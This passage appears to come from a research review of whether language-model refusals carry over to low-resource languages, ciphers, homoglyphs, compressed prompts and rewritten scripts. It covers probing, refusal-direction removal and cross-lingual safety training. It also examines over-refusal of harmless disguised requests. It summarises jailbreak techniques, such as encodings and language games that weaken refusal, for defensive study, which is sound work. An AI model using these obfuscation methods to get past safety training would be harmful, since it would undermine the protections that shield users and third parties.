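Ifebi and colleagues found that the signal separating harmful from harmless requests was weak in some cases and missing in others. They trained a separate probe in each language on translations of harmful requests and matching harmless ones. For languages in the top three tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even in languages such as Swahili where models often failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models.

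The researchers also measured the angle between the directions that the probes used in each language and those used in English. It was 40° to 65° in the best-resourced languages and 85° to 90° in the least-resourced. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, so the harmfulness information in the least-resourced languages has little in common with that in English. But models refused reliably in several languages at 40° to 65°, so a large angle doesn't by itself prevent refusal.

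Ifebi and colleagues conclude that harmful requests in mid-resource languages produce a signal too weak to trigger refusal, and that in the rarest languages the signal breaks down. They say it also breaks down when Hindi and other languages are respelled in Latin letters. But their plots of separation, probe accuracy and angles cover only plain translation, so the evidence for this is mostly the refusal rates, some of which looked like processing errors.

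### Why the language results conflict

The results conflict most clearly where studies used the same models and languages. Aziz and colleagues could detect harmfulness in Yoruba in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Ifebi and colleagues found almost no signal in the late layers of those two models. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since Aziz and colleagues read the middle layers. But they also took their direction from other languages, which should have made harmfulness harder to detect in Yoruba, whereas Ifebi and colleagues trained their probe on Yoruba itself.

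A second possible reason is the choice of harmless prompts. Ifebi and colleagues made theirs by changing only the harmful words in each request, keeping the sentence structure and length. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar sets, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A probe could partly separate Aziz and colleagues' two groups by subject or phrasing rather than by harmfulness.

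In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests, using English requests from AdvBench and Alpaca. They then tested the probes on AdvBench requests rewritten to be innocent, so that a request about making a weapon became one about making bread. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original requests to 20.6% on the innocent versions, most of which the probe classified as harmful. Rephrasing the innocent requests raised accuracy to 96.0%, so the probe had been relying heavily on sentence patterns. On the original data, simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

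Aziz and colleagues tested their classifier on harmful requests from other sources, including native speakers' translations and requests specific to Indonesia. But they took the harmless requests from their original collection, so the classifier could pass this test by recognizing ordinary Alpaca instructions rather than harm. Their removal experiments are stronger evidence that the direction matters for refusal, though they ran them in high-resource languages, where nobody doubted that the models recognized harm.

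Prompt choice may also explain the conflict with Oppong and colleagues, who found negative values for Amharic in the Llama and Qwen models. A negative value means harmful requests score lower on average, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC well above 0.5. For Qwen, the two studies used almost the same layer (16 and 15), so the layer probably doesn't explain the conflict. They differed in their prompts and in whether the direction came from English alone or from ten languages. Running both analyses on one set of matched requests would show which difference matters.

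### A cipher that the model learns from examples

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank studied how a model gets from detecting sensitive content to refusing. The attention part of each layer contains many heads, which work in parallel. Frank looked for a "gate", a head that responds to sensitive content and influences later heads that push towards refusal. To find a candidate, Frank swapped heads' activations between sensitive prompts and matched harmless ones. Frank then disabled the candidate to see whether later heads contributed less. Five of the six later heads tested in Qwen3 8B did, as did three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma 2 2B.

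Frank then enciphered the sensitive prompts with an invented letter substitution that each model had to learn from examples in the prompt. Each model had 120 pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts. The Phi and Gemma pairs concerned harmful requests, but Qwen's pairs concerned politically sensitive subjects in China and so test a different kind of refusal.

The cipher reduced the detection score by 88% in Phi, 70% in Gemma and 66% in Qwen. At the gate, enciphered sensitive prompts scored about the same as harmless controls. The gate also had much less influence. The effect of swapping its activations fell by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and 70% in Qwen. In Phi's later layers, the score for enciphered prompts rose above the score for harmless ones. One interpretation is that Phi extracted some information about the request after the gate had acted.

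A simpler explanation is that the models couldn't read the cipher. They mostly replied as if it were a puzzle to decode. Even the later rise may not reflect the request's meaning. The harmless prompts were in ordinary text, so any enciphered prompt might produce the same rise. Testing enciphered harmless prompts would show whether it does. Frank leaves both explanations open and limits the conclusion to this cipher.

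Frank also tried to restore refusal by inserting the gate's activations from the ordinary prompt into the run with the enciphered one. An automatic check counted 58 refusals out of 120 in Phi, compared with none under the cipher alone. Qwen still refused none, but it had refused only nine of the ordinary prompts by the same check. The gate also has little effect by itself in normal use. Intervening on Phi's gate alone left 32 of 33 refusals intact, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left only eight.

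### Prompts compressed into vectors

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tests a format that no person could write. Context compression uses a separate network, the encoder, to turn a long text into a shorter series of vectors, which the main model reads in place of the tokens. Developers train the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the text, but don't train it specifically to preserve refusal. Developers normally compress only background documents, but Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request.

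Encoding harmful requests reduced the refusal rate from 62.82% to 10.9% in one version of Mistral 7B and from 96.15% to 36.54% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rate fell much less in Llama 2 7B, from 97.44% to 85.9%, but that model was tested with a different encoder from Llama 3.1's. The models almost never refused harmless requests, whether encoded or not.

Nguyen and Lin measured activations in Mistral and Llama 2 along a direction that, in ordinary text, separated requests the models refused from those they did not. Compressing harmful requests moved their average score along this direction from clearly positive to negative, close to that of requests the models would answer. This seems to explain Mistral's behaviour, but Llama 2 still refused most of the compressed requests, so a direction that predicts refusal in one format can fail to predict it in another.

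Nguyen and Lin then restored refusal by changing the compressed vectors. They calculated how the vectors shift when a request includes a note that it violates safety guidelines, and added that shift to vectors that a classifier judged unsafe. On AdvBench, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 20.38% to 67.31%, slightly above its rate for uncompressed requests. The ability to refuse had survived compression. But because the added shift in effect labels the request as forbidden, the result doesn't show whether the model could have recognized this without it.

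### Removing the refusal direction across scripts

For Bin Safi, the relevant cases were rewritten requests that models had refused. The experiment computed a refusal direction from requests in ordinary Arabic or English and removed it while the model answered the same kinds of request in Arabizi or leetspeak. If refusals disappeared, they probably depended on the same mechanism as refusals of ordinary text. The table sets the results beside the share of harmful requests that the model engaged with in that form:

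| Model | Rewriting | Engaged | Refusals tested | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |

Removing a random direction eliminated no refusals. Bin Safi concludes that refusals come from the ordinary mechanism when a model reads a rewritten request poorly, and mostly from something else when it reads it well. The figures fit a gradual decline better than two separate groups, because Gemma 3 27B engaged with most Arabizi requests and lost an intermediate share of its refusals.

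With only five cases, it is also hard to tell whether the effect depends on how well the model reads a rewriting or on the type of rewriting. The two smallest effects are both in leetspeak, which developers may have included in safety training, so models could have learned to refuse harmful requests in leetspeak separately from those in English. Llama's zero is less striking than it looks because removing the English direction eliminated only 22% to 30% of its refusals in ordinary English.

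Changing how text is written seems to have an effect separate from changing the language. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, removing a refusal direction computed in English, Arabic or Hindi eliminated 33% to 92% of refusals in the other languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the Arabic direction eliminated 51% of English refusals by a looser measure, but removing the English direction had almost no effect on refusals in leetspeak, which is respelled English.

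Bin Safi also copied last-token activations from a run with the ordinary request into a run with the rewritten one. This could restore refusal, but copying from an unrelated harmful request worked about as well. Those activations seem to contain a general signal to refuse, so the experiment couldn't locate the point at which the model loses the meaning of a particular request.

### Do languages and ciphers fail differently?

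The evidence suggests a difference between languages and other formats, but it may depend more on how well the model reads the format than on whether the format is a language. In many languages that models read moderately well, harmful requests still produce a signal, and adding the English direction restores some refusals. In Frank's cipher, the signal at the gate was almost absent, but probes for Yoruba and Zulu also performed close to chance in late layers. Leetspeak is a kind of encoding, yet the models that read it well refused most requests through a mechanism that the English direction didn't capture.

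Refusal may fail differently when a request is written as code. *HARC* (2026) found that requests rewritten with Ren and colleagues' CodeAttack method lost both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal, so the model represented them much like harmless requests. A role-play jailbreak suppressed only the refusal signal. Models can generally read code, so poor reading is a less likely explanation for the CodeAttack result.

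Probes alone can't settle the question, even with well-matched prompts. A sufficiently flexible probe can find patterns in arbitrary labels. Frank found that probes trained on shuffled labels reached 100% accuracy, but fell to chance on a category left out of training, while the real probes stayed above 90%. Even passing this check shows only that the information is present. If a probe fails, that rules out the information only in the form and at the layer tested, so the model could still represent harm along a different direction in a rare language, or recognize it several layers later.

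A stronger comparison would give one model the same requests as translations and as ciphers, measure recovery for each request, and then read and change the activations. The right fix depends on the result. Recalibration may be enough if the model recognizes the harm but the signal is weak, but if the model doesn't represent the harm at all, it needs training to understand the format better. Refusal rates can't distinguish these two cases, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew its probe of encoded prompts because the probe couldn't reliably distinguish them either.

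## Does a high refusal rate in a rare format mean the model is safe?

A filter that blocks every message containing Base64 would stop 100% of harmful Base64 requests, and so would a model that decoded each request and recognized the harm. To tell them apart, testers also have to send harmless requests in Base64 and count the refusals.

### The harm gap

The harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones in the same format. Some papers, including the one by Aziz and colleagues, call it selectivity. A model that refused every harmful request and no harmless one would have a gap of 100 points. The Base64 filter would have a gap of zero, but so would a model that answered everything, so interpreting the gap requires both rates.

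Researchers already use harmless requests to test for excessive caution in ordinary text. *XSTest* (2023) uses safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both refusal of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Testing harmless requests as well can change the conclusion about a defence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two defences that did about equally well on harmful requests. On 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming, the undefended model refused 53%, one defended model refused 66%, and the other refused almost all.

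A hint of the same problem appeared in the first study of Base64. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request under several role-play jailbreaks, but also refused their harmless control question. Few later studies of encodings followed this up. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven papers on rewritten requests and two benchmarks of excessive refusal. Of these, only Handa and colleagues had put a set of harmless requests through their ciphers and reported how often the replies were wrongly flagged. Studies of languages, such as the one by Aziz and colleagues, include harmless requests more often.

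### Four models and 200 requests

Zhang and colleagues measured the harm gap in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used requests from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For example, one harmful request is about setting up a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks about businesses that have misused donations. Some of the harmless requests are borderline, so even a good model may refuse a few.

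The researchers replaced 21 Latin letters, counting capitals separately, with Cyrillic look-alikes. "What time is it?" becomes "Whаt tіmе іѕ іt?" in this version. A sentence in front of each request announced the encoding. With 100 requests in each group, the refusals in this table are both counts and percentages:

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Gap | Homoglyphs: harmful | Homoglyphs: harmless | Gap |
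|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

In homoglyphs, Llama refused exactly as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so it looks like the safest of the four models only if we count harmful requests alone. All four look safe by that measure. Unlike Llama, Qwen kept most of the gap between its refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Mistral's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 63, so the rise in its refusals of harmful requests, from 38 to 91, doesn't show that homoglyphs make it much safer.

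Most of these differences are too large to be chance. If p and q are the two refusal rates and each comes from n requests, the 95% margin of error for the gap is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For Qwen in homoglyphs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100), or about 0.11, so its gap is 61 points, plus or minus 11. The fall from plain text is clear for Llama, Tülu and Qwen, but Mistral's fall of 9 points could be due to chance.

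The gaps in homoglyphs for Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B differ by 45 points. Both models start from the same pretrained model, so the difference must come from their later training.

The models could also read the format. When asked, they restored the original text of 88% to 98% of the harmful requests. They did about as well on the harmless requests, except for Tülu, which restored 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones. So difficulty in decoding the harmless requests does not alone explain why the models refused them more often.

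### The effect of announcing an encoding

The homoglyph test changes two things at once, the letters and the announcement in front of them. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues added a wrapper condition, in which the same announcement precedes a request in ordinary letters. They ran all three conditions again, so the figures differ slightly from those above:

| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Wrapper only | Homoglyphs | Gap: plain | Wrapper only | Homoglyphs |
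|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 83 | 99 | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 | 12 | 33 | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16 | 46 | 50 | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 12 | 64 | 36 | 48 | 27 |

Llama lost 67 of its 84 points to the announcement alone, before any letters changed. Qwen lost only 2 of 27 points to the announcement, so nearly all of its loss came from the letters. Anyone comparing plain text directly with homoglyphs would have attributed both models' losses to the letters. The announcement also accounts for most of Tülu's loss, but it widened Mistral's gap by making the model refuse more harmful requests.

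In CipherChat, cipher instructions combined with unsafe examples made GPT-4 far less cautious. Here, a one-sentence announcement made Llama refuse almost everything, so the wrapper around a request can make a model either more or less cautious.

The wrapper condition is flawed too, because it falsely tells the model that a readable request is encoded. The model might respond by repeating the request or trying to decode it. In this condition, Mistral repeated the request in 38% of its replies, though in some of them it may have been quoting the request before answering. Llama's 83 refusals of harmless requests could therefore reflect some confusion as well as caution. Sending homoglyphs with no announcement would measure the effect of the letters directly.

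### A second alphabet gives a different result

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings. Most were unusable because the models either couldn't read them or repeated the encoded text so often that the refusal rates meant little. Apart from homoglyphs, only mathematical bold, a separate set of Unicode characters meant for formulas, passed both checks on more than one model. It turns the example into "𝐖𝐡𝐚𝐭 𝐭𝐢𝐦𝐞 𝐢𝐬 𝐢𝐭?"

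| Model | Homoglyphs: harmful | Harmless | Gap | Bold: harmful | Harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 99 | 0 | 59 | 41 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 33 | 59 | 86 | 9 | 77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93 | 51 | 42 | 44 | 6 | 38 |

Mistral is missing because it couldn't read the bold letters at all. The judge still counted all 200 of its replies as refusals, so a test with only harmful requests and no comprehension check would have given it a perfect score.

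The first result didn't hold for the second alphabet, bold letters. Llama still had a small harm gap, and Qwen's was almost as large as in plain text. The researchers accept that they can't claim encodings in general eliminate the gap.

The other main claim, that the models barely differ in how often they refuse harmful requests, also depends on the alphabet. In homoglyphs, the four models' refusal rates on harmful requests were within 8 points of each other, but in bold letters, the rates for the three models that could read them ranged from 44% to 86%. Ranking the models by their bold-letter rates is misleading, because Llama refused more harmful requests than Tülu but was worse at telling them from harmless ones.

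Tülu's results also show that the harm gap doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. Tülu's gap was about 40 points in both alphabets, but in homoglyphs it refused half the harmless requests, while in bold letters it failed to refuse more than half the harmful ones. Only the second is the failure that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

### How the gap changed during Tülu 3's training

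Comparing finished models can't show which part of their training matters, because they differ in so many ways. The developers of Tülu 3 published its training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) and released the model as it stood after each of the usual three stages: imitation, learning from pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions:

| | After imitation | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
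|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| Plain: gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Homoglyphs: harmful refused | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Homoglyphs: harmless refused | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Homoglyphs: gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |
| Shortfall from plain text | 35 | 50 | 34 |

A test with only harmful requests would have found no change or a slight decline, since refusals of those requests in homoglyphs fell from 99% to 94%. But the harm gap rose by 26 points, with a 95% interval of 14 to 38. Almost all of the change was in harmless requests, which the model refused less often. The training data include harmless requests chosen to reduce excessive refusal, and these probably contained no homoglyphs. If so, a greater willingness to answer carried over from ordinary text to the new format.

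Homoglyphs trailed plain text by 35 points at the start of training, 50 after the preference stage, which mainly helped plain text, and 34 after the reinforcement stage, which mainly helped homoglyphs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training improved both by nearly the same amount and so never narrowed the gap, which is true only when comparing the start with the end. With 100 requests per group, though, the changes in between could be noise.

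The overall result is similarly uncertain. If we treat the eight rates behind it as independent, the shortfall changed by −1 point, with a margin of about 19 points either way. Matching individual requests would probably reduce that margin, but the researchers hadn't kept request-level records for plain text. A large shortfall remained after training, though training may have reduced it moderately.

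### What counted as a refusal?

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each reply was a refusal, using instructions from JailbreakBench. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that a reply also counts as a refusal if it only repeats the request or is irrelevant to it.

Two AI models from other developers checked a sample of 200 replies using the same definition, and their verdicts mostly matched the judge's. But they attributed 63% and 49% of the judged refusals to repetition or irrelevance, so by their estimates about half or more of the "refusals" weren't refusals in the ordinary sense. In another check, the researchers gave the judge 1,500 "replies" containing only encoded text, and it called every one a refusal.

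To control for this, they recalculated each gap without the replies that repeated the request (echoes), and the homoglyph results hardly changed. Llama had 11 echoes in one set of requests and 26 in the other, and its gap stayed at zero without them. But this check did not remove irrelevant replies, so Llama's 99 refusals of harmless requests may include many replies about something else.

Nawal and colleagues found a similar mixture in replies that a judge had labelled non-harmful. In an automated check of 200 of these replies in Chinese and Hindi from small models, 40.0% were real refusals, and 51.5% objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Real refusals made up 70% to 91% in larger open models and closed ones, so the labels are probably more reliable for stronger models.

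The scoring rule also helps explain an apparent conflict with Bin Safi, who found that refusal collapses in rewritten scripts and off-topic text takes its place. Here are Bin Safi's averages for harmful requests, first as reported and then with off-topic and unusable replies added to the refusals, roughly as Zhang and colleagues' judge would count them:

| Rewriting | Real refusals only | Off-topic and unusable included | Ordinary form, counted the second way |
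|---|---|---|---|
| Arabizi | 25.4% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| ITRANS | 31.8% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| Leetspeak | 47.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% |

The collapse disappears under the second rule. *Minionese* counts almost any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, and by that rule the same Arabizi replies would give a failure rate of up to 75%. The two studies used different formats and mostly different models, so they may not have measured the same behaviour, but their refusal rates don't contradict each other.

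The harm gap is much less sensitive to this choice. Suppose a model gives an off-topic reply or an echo to a share m of the requests, harmful and harmless alike. It treats the rest as it would in plain text, refusing a share h of the harmful ones and b of the harmless ones. If the misfires count as refusals, the two rates are

m + (1 − m)h and m + (1 − m)b

If they don't count, the rates are (1 − m)h and (1 − m)b. Either way, the gap is (1 − m)(h − b).

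Qwen's plain-text refusal rates were 92% and 11%. With a misfire rate m of 21%, the formula predicts 94% and 30% if misfires count as refusals, and 73% and 9% if they don't. The gap is 64 points either way. Qwen's actual rates in homoglyphs were 91% and 30%, close to the first pair. The same calculation fits Tülu with m at 38% and Llama with m at 99%, but it doesn't fit Mistral, which refused 91 harmful requests when the formula predicts about 77.

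So for three of the four models, the homoglyph results are roughly what we would expect if the model failed to engage with some share of requests regardless of content and handled the rest normally. These failures need not be equally common in both sets, though, as Llama's echoes show. They could also be either blanket refusals, which would be a problem with safety training, or off-topic replies, which would mean that the model wasn't using what it could read.

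The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests could also shrink because a rare format makes a model readier to refuse everything, like lowering the threshold on a harmfulness score. As refusals of harmful requests approach 100%, refusals of harmless ones can keep rising, so the gap closes even if the model still scores harmful requests higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A graded measure of how strongly each model leaned towards refusing might show whether this happened.

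### Errors that make a model look safer

Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects they found in testing methods, many of them in their own. They say six of these make models look safer than they are, including leaving out harmless requests and counting echoes as refusals.

A third mistake is omitting the plain-text baseline, and it misled the researchers. At first they had results for Tülu 3 only on encoded text, and they took the fall in refusals of harmless requests as a sign that training was repairing the gap in encoded text. They then found that refusals in plain text had fallen by almost the same amount, so most of the change had nothing to do with the encoding.

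The other three were mistakes in record-keeping and scoring. The software recorded a failure to decode for some things it had never measured. The comprehension test marked a nearly perfect restoration as a failure if one word was wrong, and correcting this moved 328 cases from "could not decode" to "decoded". Errors like these hide safety failures because researchers set aside formats they think the model can't read. Finally, the researchers had not run the echo check on the Tülu 3 results, though they had required it for their other results. When they ran it, four of nine results failed, but homoglyphs passed at every stage.

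They argue that such errors tend to make models look safer than they are, because a broken test usually finds no successful attacks and people don't look for bugs when the result is good. That is plausible, but a list of errors from one project is weak evidence for it, and scoring errors can easily make a model look less safe instead. Their own judge flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless plain-text requests as successful jailbreaks, which is why they report no attack success rates.

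The echo check may also have biased the results toward the main finding. Across 27 combinations of model and encoding, it tended to reject those with larger harm gaps, which are evidence against a collapse.

### Is it wrong to refuse disguised text?

Few people have an honest reason to write to a chatbot in Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Refusing such messages does little harm to ordinary users and blocks anyone using the letters to hide a harmful request. Llama's behaviour might therefore be what a developer wants.

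Some developers already recommend filters that work this way. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, detect encoded text by counting characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for common strings, so enciphered text breaks into many short ones. In their example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English and 294 in a Caesar cipher, or 4.8 characters per token against 2.1. A threshold between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the tokenizer, separated encoded from ordinary prompts with over 99% accuracy. They tested the filter by encoding about 20,000 prompts from public datasets in five ways, and counted every blocked message as a success, even if it was harmless before encoding. Because the filter ignores meaning, its harm gap is near zero by design.

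Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether blanket refusal is right. They reply to the objection that their finding is about what the test can measure, not how models should behave. Llama and Qwen behave very differently in homoglyphs but score about the same. Whichever behaviour a developer prefers, they can't tell from the score which one a model has.

Blanket refusal makes more sense for some formats than others. Programmers use Base64 every day, and Arabic and Hindi speakers often write in Latin letters, so refusing everything in those formats would shut out many ordinary users. Zychlinski and Kainan's method did not reliably distinguish Chinese and Arabic from encoded text until they added a second tokenizer. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, instead pairs risky examples with harmless ones in the same format. Its harmless Base64 example decodes to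 "Hello World".

Blanket refusal is weak evidence that safety training has generalized, and it may not even extend to another unusual alphabet. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests written in homoglyphs but only 59% of those in mathematical bold.

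## Which kinds of training carry over to formats they never covered?

A developer who finds that a model complies with harmful requests in Base64 can add Base64 refusals to its training data. The model will probably refuse such requests afterwards, but it may still comply with harmful requests in other formats. To check whether a training method carries over, researchers test the model in at least one held-out format, meaning one they left out of the training data.

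A good score in a held-out format isn't enough to credit the training method, because the model may have scored just as well before. Comparing two methods also requires the same starting model and similar amounts of training. Tülu 3's later training stages, for example, made it more likely to answer harmless requests written in homoglyphs, but those stages differed in data, method and length, so it's hard to say what caused the change. "Held out" usually means only that the researchers left the format out of their own training. Meta and Alibaba have not published the safety data behind their Llama and Qwen models, so those models may already have been trained on the format.

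### Language games with adjustable rules

A language game changes words by a rule, as Pig Latin does. In a custom language game, researchers invent the rule and can adjust its settings. Suppose the rule is to insert a syllable next to every vowel. The settings are which syllable to insert and on which side of the vowel:

| Setting | "What time is it?" |
|---|---|
| "ub" before each vowel | Whubat tubimube ubis ubit? |
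| "op" before each vowel | Whopat topimope opis opit? |
| "ub" after each vowel | Whaubt tiubmeub iubs iubt? |

Anyone who can read one of these lines can soon read the others. Changing a game's setting alters almost every word but keeps the difficulty about the same, so these games are useful as held-out formats. If a model learns to refuse harmful requests under one setting but complies under another, it is unlikely to be because the second is harder to read.

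In *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, Peng (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse harmful requests written in custom language games. The model still failed to recognize harmful requests in other games, and Peng concluded that safety training does not generalize across linguistic formats.

An experiment on one model can't support a conclusion that broad, but the result is plausible. A model could learn to refuse in a game by learning what alarming words look like in it. "Poison" becomes "puboubisubon" under the first setting in the table and "popoopisopon" under the second, so a model that had only memorized the first spelling wouldn't recognize the second. For its training to carry over, the model would have to connect the disguised word to the ordinary one, and training on a single game doesn't require that.

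### Four languages in training, six held out

Training across natural languages has produced better results. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They then tested the models in those languages and in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese.

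This method needs no example replies. It uses two copies of a model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the request in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives the request in English, with an instruction to reason in English and then reply in Bengali. Because the model usually refuses the English version, the teacher usually refuses too. Training adjusts only the student, until its predictions resemble the teacher's.

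The method measures how far apart the two copies are at each token. If the student gives token v the probability p_S(v) and the teacher gives it p_T(v), the divergence is

D = Σ p_S(v) log(p_S(v) / p_T(v))

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a reply could start with only two words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The teacher gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. If training raises the student's probability of refusing to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04.

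Most tokens in a reply have little to do with whether it is a refusal, so Qin and colleagues give each token a weight, which is the product of two factors. The first is high when the teacher is confident about the next token, and the second is high when the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability. In the example, the second factor falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as the student learns to refuse. The weights helped only modestly. For Llama 3 8B, they reduced the average failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%, and even without them the method beat most of the alternatives.

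The table compares self-distillation with ordinary imitation of example replies, using the requests that Deng and colleagues published in 2023. The figures are percentages of replies that were unsafe or unusable.

| Language | In the new training? | Llama 3 8B before | Imitation | Self-distillation | Qwen3 8B before | Imitation | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 22.2 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
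| Korean | No | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Javanese | No | 39.4 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 35.9 | 16.8 |
| Swahili | No | 69.5 | 50.8 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 67.6 |

For Llama, imitation did slightly better than self-distillation in Bengali. But in Swahili, which neither method covered, imitation left about half the replies unsafe or unusable, while self-distillation reduced the number from 219 to 13 out of 315. In Javanese, also a held-out language, imitation did nearly as well as self-distillation, so testing a method in only one held-out language can give misleading results.

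The other methods that Qin and colleagues tried on Llama show a similar split. Direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse replies, left the Swahili failure rate at 53.3%, and two of its variants raised it to about 77%. Two earlier methods that also transfer behaviour from a high-resource language did better, at 28.3% and 14.9%. But the method that reached 14.9% raised Llama's failure rate in Bengali from 14.0% to 22.2%.

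The Swahili figures for Qwen3 8B mostly reflect how well it can write Swahili. In the version of self-distillation where the teacher writes the practice replies, 63.8% of the trained model's replies counted as failures, made up of 6.7% that were unsafe and 57.1% that were unusable. Qin and colleagues found that the model reasoned safely in English and then couldn't produce a valid reply. They report that unusable replies were negligible except when Qwen models were tested in Swahili, so Llama's improvement seems to be a real reduction in unsafe answers.

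Some of the rival methods also damaged the model. After imitation training, Llama's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%, worse than guessing among four options. That damage may partly explain the model's poor Swahili result. But direct preference optimization lowered the score only to 41.5% and still failed in Swahili, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

### What the teacher needs to see

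Comparisons between whole methods change many things at once. Qin and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they kept the self-distillation method and changed only what the teacher saw. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over all ten languages:

| Extra information for the teacher | Unsafe or unusable replies | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no training) | 21.2% | 48.2% |
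| A ready-made refusal | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| The request in English | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| An instruction to reason in English | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| Both the English request and the instruction | 2.0% | 48.2% |

Giving the teacher the correct refusal worked worst, both for safety and for general ability. Qin and colleagues suggest that this teaches a shortcut instead of transferring the model's existing caution. The differences were smaller in Qwen3 8B, where giving the teacher the English request without the instruction did worse than giving it the correct refusal. The full combination still worked best for both models.

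The method can extend a model's refusals from English to other languages only if the model already refuses reliably in English and the researchers have good translations of the training requests. Chinese also worked as the teacher's language, lowering Qwen3 8B's average failure rate from 21.7% to 11.8%, compared with 10.0% when the teacher's language was English.

A falling failure rate can also hide a rise in refusals of harmless requests. Qin and colleagues checked general ability with the knowledge test and school mathematics problems, but neither would show whether the model had begun refusing ordinary questions in Javanese. Testing it on matched harmless requests in the six held-out languages would settle this. The result is still notable because the new training included no examples in those languages, whereas recalibrating a threshold, as Aziz and colleagues did, requires labelled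 examples in each language.

Some training can also carry over to a new script, as from standard Arabic to Arabizi. Unlike Peng's games, widely used languages and scripts were probably in the model's pretraining data, and the model may already connect their words with English ones. That could explain why refusal carries over better to Swahili than to an invented game, but nobody has trained one model both ways to check.

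### Training against disturbances inside the model

Latent adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for inputs that its developers haven't thought of. During training, an algorithm searches for changes to the model's activations that would make it give a harmful reply. The model then learns to refuse despite those changes. Because the changes are made inside the model, the training doesn't need an example of every format that might cause similar changes.

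Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, applied this method to Llama 2 7B in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic. They held out Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese. After each round of adversarial training, they also trained the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its general ability, either in several languages or only in English. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered:

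| Training | English | Mandarin | Greek | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| English only | 7.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Six languages, multilingual conversations | 2.7 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Six languages, English conversations | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

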